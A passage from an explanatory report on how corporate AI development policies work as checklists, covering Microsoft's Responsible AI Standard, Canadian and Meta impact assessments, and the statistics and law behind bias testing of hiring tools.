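# Corporate AI Development Policies as Checklists: What Bias Tests, Approvals and Incident Plans Guarantee

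## What an AI development policy asks for at each stage

An AI development policy is a company's rules for how its staff plan, build, release and monitor AI systems. In most companies it works as a checklist. Before a team starts to build, it fills in a form about what the system is for and whom it might harm. Before launch, the team runs the required tests and collects the required signatures. After launch, it monitors the system and follows a written procedure when something goes wrong. Many companies that build AI now have such a policy, which may cover anything from software that ranks job applications to a customer-service chatbot. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models often have a separate release policy for rarer and more serious dangers, such as a model that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack.

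Specialists from several departments usually write the policy together. Microsoft's 2022 version came from a core working group of more than 30 research scientists, lawyers, designers, engineers and other experts, according to the company's reference guide to it. The policy applies mainly to product teams, along with the managers and reviewers named on the forms. It has the same force as any other management instruction. An employee who ignores it may face discipline, and the company can rewrite it at any time. A job applicant rejected by a badly tested screening tool may have rights under discrimination or data protection law, but usually has none under the policy.

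### The four stages

The usual items fall into four stages. The right-hand column uses the example of an imaginary team building a tool to help recruiters choose whom to interview.

| Stage | Usual items | What the hiring-tool team does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-development | Statement of intended use; impact assessment (a written account of what the system is for, whom it may harm and how); check against lists of forbidden and sensitive uses; approval to start | Writes down that recruiters will rely on the tool's scores and that wrongly rejected applicants will bear its errors, then sends this to a reviewer |
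| Development | Review of the training data; release criteria (results, fixed in advance, that the system must reach before launch); tests of accuracy, bias and security; documentation of known limits | Decides how large a gap between men's and women's chances of selection it will tolerate, then measures the gap |
| Deployment | Comparison of final results with the release criteria; sign-off (a named person's or committee's recorded approval to proceed); instructions for users; release to a small group first | Gets a signature from the responsible manager and gives the tool to two recruiting offices before the rest |
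| Post-deployment | Monitoring; a channel for complaints; an incident plan (a written procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and learning from a failure); periodic re-assessment | Tracks selection figures each month and knows who can switch the tool off |

Real projects may return to an earlier stage or skip part of one. When a team adds a new use to a live product, that use starts at the first stage. A company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model has little role in training that model, so its second stage consists mostly of testing a model it cannot change.

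### Where the items come from

Checklists from different companies look alike partly because companies draw on the same outside documents. In the United States, a common source is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework divides the work into four functions: Govern (set the rules and assign responsibility), Map (work out what the system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (test for it) and Manage (act on the results). A companion Playbook lists what a company's policy should contain, including much of what appears in the table above: testing and validation, legal and risk review, a schedule for monitoring and audits, and incident plans that staff have tried out. The Playbook also recommends keeping an inventory of the company's AI systems and extending the rules to systems from outside suppliers,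 which a policy about development can easily omit. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

NIST's guidance does not set a pass mark, which is probably unavoidable in guidance meant for every industry. It describes a typical way to score a risk, which is to multiply its impact by its likelihood and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. How much red a company should accept depends on its own "risk tolerance", so a company can adopt all the guidance's headings and still have to decide for itself what counts as failing.

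Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which a company controls its AI work. An outside auditor checks that these exist and operate. According to the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, an unofficial guide, auditors check Microsoft against its own internal Standard for its 42001 certification. If that is right, the certificate partly shows that Microsoft follows rules it wrote itself.

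The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these sources with the force of law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include CV-sorting software for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Companies that supply such systems will need a documented quality management system. According to the Commission's *Article 17* page, it must cover design, development, testing, risk management and data handling, and include procedures for monitoring systems on the market and reporting incidents. These requirements are close to the four-stage checklist.

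The obligation does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, which Europe's standards bodies had failed to deliver by the Commission's deadlines of April 2025 and then August 2025. A standard for the quality management system now exists, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) presents it as a structured way to meet Article 17. As of October 2026, the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

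### What makes an item a gate

A gate is a point in a project that a team may not pass until it has met a stated requirement. Many checklist items only look like gates, and the quickest way to tell is to check for four parts: a trigger (the event before which the team must act), evidence the team must produce, a standard the evidence must meet, and a consequence if the evidence falls short.

The item "test the system for bias" names only a kind of evidence. It has no trigger, so a team can run the test a month after launch and still tick the box. It also has no standard, so any result will do, however bad. A more complete item would read: "Before the first outside customer gets access, the team shows that the tool's error rate is below 5% for every group in the test set; if it is higher for any group, the launch waits until a new version passes." This version has all four parts, and it is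 also a blocking test, one whose failure stops a launch. Without the last clause, the same test with the same threshold would only record the error rate.

It also matters what sort of thing an item calls for, because documents, tests, approvals and plans fail in different ways.

A team fails a documentation requirement only if the document is missing or incomplete. An impact assessment that predicts serious harm can be as complete as one that predicts none, so its findings won't affect the schedule unless somebody has to read it and agree to it. A test can come out badly even when the team has done everything on the list, but whether that matters depends on the standard for passing and the consequence of failing. An approver who is able to refuse can stop a project whatever the documents and tests contain. Plans are the hardest to judge in advance. At launch, a reviewer can confirm that an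 incident plan exists and perhaps that the staff have rehearsed it, but not that it will work.

Most policies mix the four, and combining a weak item with a strong one can make the weak one stronger. For example, a form becomes a gate once a reviewer must accept it before work continues. The combination can also weaken the strong item, as when a failed test leads only to a plan.

### Microsoft's Standard of 2022

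Both combinations occur in the Responsible AI Standard, v2, which Microsoft (2022) released to outside readers in June 2022. Microsoft has since replaced it, so it is now a historical document, but it lets an outsider go through a large company's checklist clause by clause. It has 17 goals under six principles, such as fairness and accountability. Each goal comes with a note on which systems it covers, and nearly all the detail sits in numbered requirements. (The goals for privacy, security and accessibility just refer teams to other Microsoft policies.) These are the requirements that matter most for whether a project can go ahead:

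| Clause | What the team must do | What follows if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A1.2 | Have reviewers examine the impact assessment and secure all required approvals | Development may not start |
| A2.1, A2.2 | Check whether the system is a "Restricted Use" or a "Sensitive Use" | If it is, further rules or a central review apply |
| F1.4, F2.4 | Set its own limits on differences between demographic groups | Rework the design, then document and publish what remains |
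| A5.7, T1.6 | Meet its own criteria for human oversight and for how well people can interpret the system | Consult reviewers and write a plan for the gap |
| RS1.8 | Meet its own criteria for reliability and safety | Reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
| RS3.4 | Pass a separate evaluation for certain Sensitive Uses | The Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed |

Only A1.2 stops a project by its own terms, and it is the only requirement in the document that contains the word "approvals". The trigger is the start of development, the evidence is the completed impact assessment, and the standard is whatever satisfies the reviewers. Without their approval, the team may not begin. This review takes place when everyone knows least about the system, because it has not been built. A1.3 requires the team to update and review its assessment at least once a year, whenever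 it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage, but it does not require a second approval, even close to launch.

The A2 clauses sort projects by how much is at stake. A team whose system meets the definition of a Restricted Use must follow the special requirements for that use. If the system is a Sensitive Use, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI, the central group that runs the programme, and follow any extra requirements from the review. Either route could end a project, depending on rules and decisions outside the published text.

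Fairness clause F1.4 covers quality of service, such as whether speech recognition works equally well for speakers with different accents. For each measure, the team documents any minimum level of performance that every group should reach and the largest difference between groups that it aims to stay within. The Standard gives no figure for either. There is a fair argument for leaving them out, because no single number could suit both a speech recogniser and a loan-scoring model, and a team that commits to a limit before testing at least can't call any result acceptable afterwards. But the people who choose the limit also have a launch date to meet, and F1.4 doesn't stop them from choosing one they already expect to pass.

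F2.4 is the corresponding clause for systems that affect who gets opportunities or resources, including employment, so it would cover the imaginary hiring tool. Suppose the tool's makers set a maximum difference of five percentage points between groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the tool selects. In the pre-release test, the tool selects 30% of the men and 22% of the women, a gap of eight points. F2.6 then requires the team to reassess the design, from the training data to the algorithm, and consult its attorney about how to handle the trade-offs. If this reduces the gap to seven points, the team documents any "justifiable factors" that account for the remaining difference (F2.7), files the results (F2.8) and publishes information about the difference for customers (F2.9). The procedure ends there, and no step in F2 bars the launch, even though the gap still exceeds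 the makers' limit by two points.

The duty to publish has some value because a customer who knows about the gap can decline to buy. Under the fairness goals, the team must also try to fix the problem first, which is more than record-keeping. But the limit in F2.4 is only a target, since a system can miss it and still be released. F3, the goal on stereotyping and demeaning outputs, has no release criteria. It requires an evaluation and a second look at the design, and the document acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for the other two kinds.

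Clauses A5.7 and T1.6 require a plan when a system fails a test. Goal A5 concerns whether the people who oversee a system can do so under realistic conditions, including knowing when and how to override it. Goal T1 concerns whether people who make decisions with the system's help, or who are subject to those decisions, can interpret its output reasonably well. If the team misses a release criterion for either goal, it consults the reviewers named in the impact assessment, and for Sensitive Uses the Office of Responsible AI as well. Together they develop a plan for "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed", which the team documents. This wording suggests that the system may be in use in the meantime. The clauses do not grant permission to launch, and a determined reviewer could presumably hold out for a better plan, but they give reviewers no explicit power to refuse.

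RS1.8 applies when a system cannot meet the criteria set under earlier clauses in the same goal, which cover acceptable error rates and the conditions under which the system should work. The team must then reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. A transcription tool that fails in noisy factories might therefore still be sold for offices, with factories listed as an unsupported use. Ending a use without withdrawing the whole system is a sensible remedy for many defects, but it relies on customers reading the documentation and following it. A3.7 applies at any point in a system's life when evidence refutes the claim that the system is fit for an intended use. The team can withdraw that use from its customer materials and alert current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. Discontinuing is the last option listed, and the only other clause that mentions it is RS3.7,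 which repeats A3.7 almost word for word.

The remaining clause, RS3.4, covers some Sensitive Uses that need stricter quality control than a system's ordinary uses. The team runs a separate evaluation for these, and if it cannot meet the release criteria, the Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed. Here a failed test does go to someone outside the product team, who can block the release or allow it. The team must also document any changes to the release criteria, which suggests that the criteria themselves could change.

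The hiring tool might well have gone to the Office anyway, as a Sensitive Use under A2.2, because it affects people's chances of work. Under the 2022 text, a project generally stops only when a reviewer or a central office withholds consent, and no test result can stop it alone. Most of the other requirements produce records, from data-set evaluations to the RS2.3 plan for rolling back a failed system. Microsoft may have been stricter in practice, since RS3.9 sends unresolved issues to the Office and a company can always hold back a product for reasons outside its policy, but the wording alone did not commit it to hold anything back.

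### The re-engineered Standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the replacement for the old Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to develop. The old Standard treated an AI system as a single unit with one team behind it. This doesn't suit products that combine several models, some from other companies, with software tools and data sources. The new structure follows how such products are built.

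The Standard's Developer Chapter covers the models, platform services and applications that Microsoft builds. The Standard's first Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications that Microsoft provides to its employees or the public. In the developer rules, core requirements apply to every technology at a given layer. Scenario requirements add to these in particular cases, such as frontier models, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and chatbots to which users may become emotionally attached. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which in practice means working out which scenarios apply to it. This structure lets Microsoft add a scenario when a new risk appears, without rewriting the whole Standard.

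The other large element is central oversight before release. An employee answers a small set of factual questions about a planned product, and an automated process assigns the requirements that match its level of risk. The requirements depend on those answers, and Microsoft reports that it has added quality controls to check that projects get the right assessment. Between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review, as did more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. A project now counts as a Sensitive Use if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These figures do not show how many launches the reviewers refused or delayed.

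The report explains this structure without reproducing the clauses, so it is unclear whether a missed release criterion still leads to a plan, as it did under A5.7. Under the Deployer Chapter, a deployment in a restricted category "cannot proceed", which is plainer than anything in the 2022 text. But for other risks, the same chapter has teams mitigate them as appropriate, then document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. The clearest blocking test in the report applies to a single product, the Ask Microsoft web agent, which answers customers' questions about products and licensing. The teams behind it run automated checks on whether its answers are safe and grounded in source material, and they halt deployment if the results fall below the required standard.

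## Impact assessments before development begins

An impact assessment is usually the first checkpoint in a project, and it was the only one at which the text of Microsoft's 2022 Standard required work to stop. The team writes it before there is anything to test, so the reviewers depend heavily on what the team tells them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is the blank form that teams used under that Standard, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) contains the instructions.

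### A CV-screening tool goes through the form

Suppose a software company wants to build the hiring tool from the previous section. The tool will read CVs and score each applicant, and recruiters at client companies will use the scores to decide whom to interview. The team first registers the project by entering the system's name, the planned release dates, and the names of the people who are filling in the form and those who will review the answers. It also describes the tool in plain language and lists the countries and languages it is being built for.

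In its guide, Microsoft suggests that the team next list every use it can think of, "no matter how outlandish", and then sort the list. Ranking applicants for shop jobs at a retail chain is an intended use, meaning one the team is designing and testing for. Rejecting everyone below a certain score without a recruiter's review is an unsupported use, meaning one the team can foresee but hasn't tested for. An applicant who hides keywords in white text to raise their score is misusing the system.

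For each intended use, the team lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to each. With a hiring tool, for example, recruiters save time, but an applicant with an unusual career may be denied an interview without ever learning why. Because the tool affects employment, the team must also name the demographic groups it will prioritise for fairness and explain how the tool might affect them.

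The team then ticks boxes about the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task and the role of humans. For a CV tool, a true answer about the role of humans can mislead reviewers. If a recruiter has to approve every interview, the team can truthfully tick the box for systems that do not proceed "unless a person approves". But a recruiter with 600 applications and time to read 40 will probably open only the top of the list, in which case the tool has rejected the other 560 people by itself.

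The project is a Sensitive Use if the team answers yes to any of three questions, which Microsoft calls triggers. Microsoft lists employment under the trigger for life opportunities, so the CV tool qualifies, and under the guide the team should report it to the Office of Responsible AI "as early as possible". The triggers are deliberately broad. In the guide's worked example, a hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, the team concludes that every use is sensitive, even scheduling nurses' shifts. The team does not have to estimate how likely the harm is, which removes one tempting way to argue that a project isn't sensitive.

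Near the end of the assessment, the team lists the harms in one table and matches each to a goal in the Standard. The guide covers a similar case, a hiring system trained on historical data that tends to favour men. Teams may copy the guide's standard wording for a mitigation into the form, but they must add their own plan for carrying it out. A reviewer can use that plan, rather than the copied wording, to judge whether the team has thought about this particular tool.

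### What a signed form guarantees

The last step is sign-off, where each reviewer's name appears beside a statement that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". At minimum, the PM (product or program manager) checks that the assessment is complete. Before starting development, the team must also get any other approvals its part of the company requires. The reviewers do not have to confirm that the answers are correct or the risks acceptable, although a good reviewer would presumably consider both.

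A signed impact assessment guarantees that the team answered the questions and that its answers are on file with somebody's name attached. If a CV-screening tool is later found to score women lower than equally qualified men, an investigator can see whether anyone foresaw it and knows whom to ask. Published answers can also help people outside the organisation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads the government's published assessments to learn how algorithms influence decisions about his clients.

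The form is weaker evidence that the answers are right. A reviewer can easily spot an empty row, but needs to know something about recruitment to notice that nobody listed applicants with a two-year career gap for cancer treatment. The form also does not show that the design changed, because the final column of the harms table holds "initial ideas for mitigations" and the team can get its signatures before building any of them.

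### Projects that nobody registers

All this assumes that the team fills in the form. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 500 US technology-industry leaders at director level or above in organisations with at least 5,000 staff. They said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight.

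That figure is uncertain because the executives were estimating how much activity had bypassed the process that would have told them about it. A marketing team's slogan generator may count the same as a tool that ranks job applicants, so the poll does not measure how much of the unapproved work was risky. EY also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells assurance and consulting services, including help with AI governance. Still, pressure to launch quickly might lead teams to skip the form. In the same poll, 85% of the leaders said their organisation put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting before launch.

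A public employer provides better evidence of the same habit. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that only 6% of provincial staff's use of generative AI websites between April and August 2025 was on Microsoft Copilot Chat, the one approved site. These employees were using outside tools rather than building their own, but a policy that starts with registration would miss both practices.

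The same audit found a related failure in the purchase of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Five of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required. Officials knew about the projects, but the vendors faced no consequence for omitting the assessments.

Canada's federal government also had trouble with registration when it introduced its own mandatory assessment. According to a Globe and Mail report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, departments had filed only one assessment by then, and it came from the Treasury Board, which wrote the rule. The government now also has a public register of 409 AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that its entries focus on technical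 capabilities and efficiency and omit much about the human judgement involved. They warn that such disclosure could become a "performative compliance exercise". A company can at least use an inventory to see which systems to ask about. It can make registration harder to skip by tying it to something the team needs, such as a budget or access to customer data.

### Teams that rate their own risk

The CV tool is easy to classify because it falls under Microsoft's employment trigger. Other projects require more judgement, often from people who want the project to go ahead and know that a high rating will mean more work. A team building a general document-ranking service might never consider the employment trigger, because Microsoft allows teams working on platform technology to list just "one or a few examples" of its uses.

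Canada tries to limit this discretion by scoring projects. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

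Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it down to Level II. That may be fair if the safeguards are good, but the department itself describes them.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A team that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a safeguard nobody can confirm earns few or no points. For the risk questions, however, it can lower a project's risk score because the team knows less about the project. If the team with 90 points could not answer questions that had contributed six of them, its score would be 84, just under 50%, and the project would drop to Level II.

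Scoring answers with points also does not remove the judgement involved in each one. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the AIA for a system that sorts applications for Canadian temporary resident visas. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one. Partly for that reason, the immigration department rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and the system was assessed at Level II. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, so outsiders have little reasoning to check.

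The researchers compared this assessment with Reddit discussions in which applicants described delays and refusals that affected job offers and family plans. One pregnant user was trying to bring her parents over before the birth. These posts do not show that the sorting system caused anyone's delay, and people who post on visa forums are not a representative sample. But a system that sorts applications can affect who waits, and a department thinking mainly about refusals could easily underrate the harm of delay.

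Even the written answers can be thin. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises work on employment insurance claims include a question about how the department will keep the system to its stated purpose. The answer opens by stressing strict adherence to the same Treasury Board rules that required the assessment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises another completed AIA because officials answered subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, but wrote little about why the system might go wrong.

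### Meta's automated reviews

Meta's staff used to review new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. These reviews cover all kinds of product changes, not only AI systems, but they work in much the same way as AI impact assessments. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" that identified the risks and set requirements. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met them. Human review would remain available for some projects, such as those with new risks, but would no longer be the default.

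Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions and keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". It said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit those the software made. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated effort, provided that humans checked it. This is a serious argument because a reviewer with hundreds of routine updates to clear has less time for the dangerous one.

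Critics inside and outside the company doubted that product teams would be careful enough. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews for AI safety and risks to young people. That is hard to reconcile with its assurance about low-risk decisions, unless it meant only the routine cases in those areas.

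Meta went ahead with automating risk reviews and cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on reporting by the New York Times. AI would review low-risk updates, with a human audit afterwards, while people would still review high-risk or novel ones. In March 2026, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was doing a first pass "in most cases". He describes manual processes as the fallback in a programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year, but does not say whether automation has reached 90%.

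Protti also says the reviews have become faster and more accurate, but gives no figures. The useful figure would be the miss rate, the share of seriously defective systems that pass review. Meta could estimate it by having experts repeat a random sample of automated reviews without seeing the software's answers. The privacy side gets some outside scrutiny. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires independent audits every other year until 2039.

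Meta's software can now pre-fill key documents, which probably means fewer blanks and more consistent answers. But if software writes the answers, a completed form is no longer good evidence that the team thought about the questions.

### Assessments written late and uses that change

Microsoft required an approved impact assessment before development, but a team can't answer some of its questions properly until it has built something. The template has sections for known limitations and for predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives. Before development, the team has to guess at these. Waiting would give it better answers but less freedom to act on them.

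Suppose the CV tool's engineers have already spent three months on a prototype trained on ten years of hiring decisions when they reach the question about whether their data is suitable. An honest answer might be that the data mostly records which people earlier managers preferred, and that the team should start again with a different measure of a good employee. Calling the data suitable and promising to monitor for bias would be much less work. Apart from the date, the resulting form would look the same as one written on the first day.

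Canada addresses the timing problem by requiring the AIA twice, at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. This is sensible, but the second assessment is meant to confirm that the answers match the system the department built, so the department can update the form without reconsidering the design. Meta's approach has an advantage here because, as Protti describes it, the software flags possible problems while engineers are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make.

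A good early assessment can still go out of date. The updates Microsoft required, including one every year and one for each new intended use, only partly deal with this, because an intended use is one the team designs and tests for. Customers can change how they use the tool on their own. A retail chain might start to reject every applicant who scores below 60, or use the tool to choose which employees to make redundant. Neither change would necessarily trigger an update, so the assessment could stay wrong until the next annual review, and perhaps longer if nobody asks customers how they are using the tool.

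Canadian departments must review their AIAs on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change. Reviews prompted by changes depend on someone watching for them. Ontario's Auditor General found that the ministry responsible for AI had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after their endorsement.

### Whether assessments change projects

There seems to be little research on whether completed assessments lead teams to change or abandon their projects. The visa study by Das and colleagues provides evidence from one case, because the researchers also read the peer review of the system by Canada's National Research Council. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Level II or above need such a review, and the department must publish it in full or in summary before the system goes into production. The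 reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple rules, because it was easier to explain.

That was a defensible choice, and the recommendation concerned modelling technique rather than harm to applicants, so the episode is weak evidence against the AIA. The Level II rating also required bias testing, a way for humans to override the system and a recourse process. These requirements may well have improved the safeguards around the model, but the documents do not show which safeguards the department would have adopted anyway.

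Canada's two-round rule could help answer the question, since comparing the first AIA with the second would show which answers changed between design and production. However, the Government of Canada tells departments to publish only the final version.

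## Bias testing and what its numbers measure

An impact assessment records a team's guesses about whom a system might treat unfairly. Once a prototype exists, the team can replace some of those guesses with measurements. A bias test compares the system's results for different groups of people. Of the items on a typical checklist, it looks most like an exam with a pass mark, but the team sets most of the exam itself, and its choices can decide the result.

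### How a bias test works

The team building the CV-screening tool first chooses which groups to compare, such as men and women. It then runs data through the tool, usually CVs from past applicants whose group the team knows.

Next it picks a measure. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of each group that the system selects. In the earlier example, this was 30% for men and 22% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 22/30, or 0.73.

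The team also sets a limit, ideally before anyone has seen the results. The result can depend on whether the limit applies to the gap or to the ratio. The tool's makers allowed a gap of five percentage points. If a client had few vacancies and the tool selected 6% of men and 2% of women, the tool would pass with a gap of four points, although a man would be three times as likely to get an interview. If it selected 96% of men and 90% of women, it would fail because the gap would be six points, even though the impact ratio would be 0.94.

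When a tool produces scores, the same tool can have different impact ratios depending on the cut-off used to select people. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with a slightly lower average for women. At a cut-off that 50% of men and 45% of women clear, the impact ratio is 0.90. If a client raises the cut-off until only 5% of men clear it, about 3.8% of women will, and the ratio drops to 0.77. The team can test several cut-offs, but its customers will choose their own.

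Finally, the team computes the result and decides what to do about it. Unless the policy requires a pass before launch, the launch can go ahead after a failed test, as it could under Microsoft's 2022 Standard.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on the impact ratio is 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate is a warning sign. The hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.73 would fail this test.

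The rule traces back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately affected Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact.

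In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One paragraph of the guidelines sets out the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

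Evidence of adverse impact does not settle a Title VII case. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the statute's three steps. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Passing or failing the four-fifths rule therefore does not determine whether an employer wins in court. The guidelines also have less legal weight than many company policies imply. In its regulatory plan, the EEOC (2026) notes that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

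The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how these requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI. The agency took it off its website in January 2025, and the guidelines themselves may soon be withdrawn too. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court later ruled against the city.

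The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), which warns that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, with effect from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

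Employers would still face legal risk after a rescission. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and disparate impact is part of the statute. Private applicants and state agencies can still sue, so employers might have to defend a tool after losing the official method for doing so.

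A company with a threshold of 0.80 in its policy would then have to justify that number, which is hard. The threshold is a convention for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and there is no statistical or ethical reason to choose exactly 0.80.

### Small groups and very large ones

Suppose the tool selects 50% of group A, and group B has only 20 applicants. If it selects eight of them, the rate is 40%, the impact ratio is 0.80 and the tool passes. If it selects one fewer, the rate is 35%, the ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails.

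A difference of one CV can easily be due to chance. If group A's rate is exactly 50%, a tool that gives everyone in group B the same 50% chance would still select seven or fewer of the 20 about 13% of the time, and so fail a test it should have passed. A tool whose long-run rate for group B is 35% should fail, but it would select eight or more about 40% of the time, which is the test's miss rate for that defect. Even a tool that selects group B at half of group A's rate would pass about 10% of the time.

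The report to management will give an impact ratio of 0.80, based on a result of eight out of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from roughly 19% to 64%, which corresponds to impact ratios from about 0.4 to 1.3.

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the rule has the opposite weakness, because a tool can pass it despite a real difference in selection rates. Rates of 50% for group A and 45% for group B give a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. But the gap is about seven times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tests. If group B had been selected at group A's rate, another 500 of its applicants would have got through.

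A significance test would catch this, because it measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. But it is a poor replacement for the ratio. It would flag rates of 50% and 49% if each group had 100,000 applicants, and it would miss some very large gaps if each had 20. A sensible policy would require the rates, the ratio and a confidence interval, and would set a minimum group size below which the result is "inconclusive". That label is useful only if the policy also requires a follow-up step, such as collecting more data before launch. Otherwise the smallest groups will get the least protection, because their results will nearly always be inconclusive.

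### Measures that cannot all agree

A team might reasonably care more about whether the tool makes the right decisions than about how many people it selects from each group. Consider two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
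| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The tool has the same error rates for both groups. Qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in either group, and so do unqualified applicants. Yet the impact ratio is 0.64, well below the four-fifths threshold. Half of the people selected from group B cannot do the job, compared with a fifth of those from group A, so a recruiter might start to distrust the tool's recommendations for group B. The team could truthfully report that the tool passed or failed, depending on which measure in the table it had written into its release criteria.

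Better engineering will not remove this conflict in general. Two papers proved as much for slightly different measures. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% are in fact qualified, and likewise for every other score.
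- Balance for the qualified: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the unqualified: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the two groups have the same share of qualified people or if it predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, y the average score of its qualified members and x the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so:

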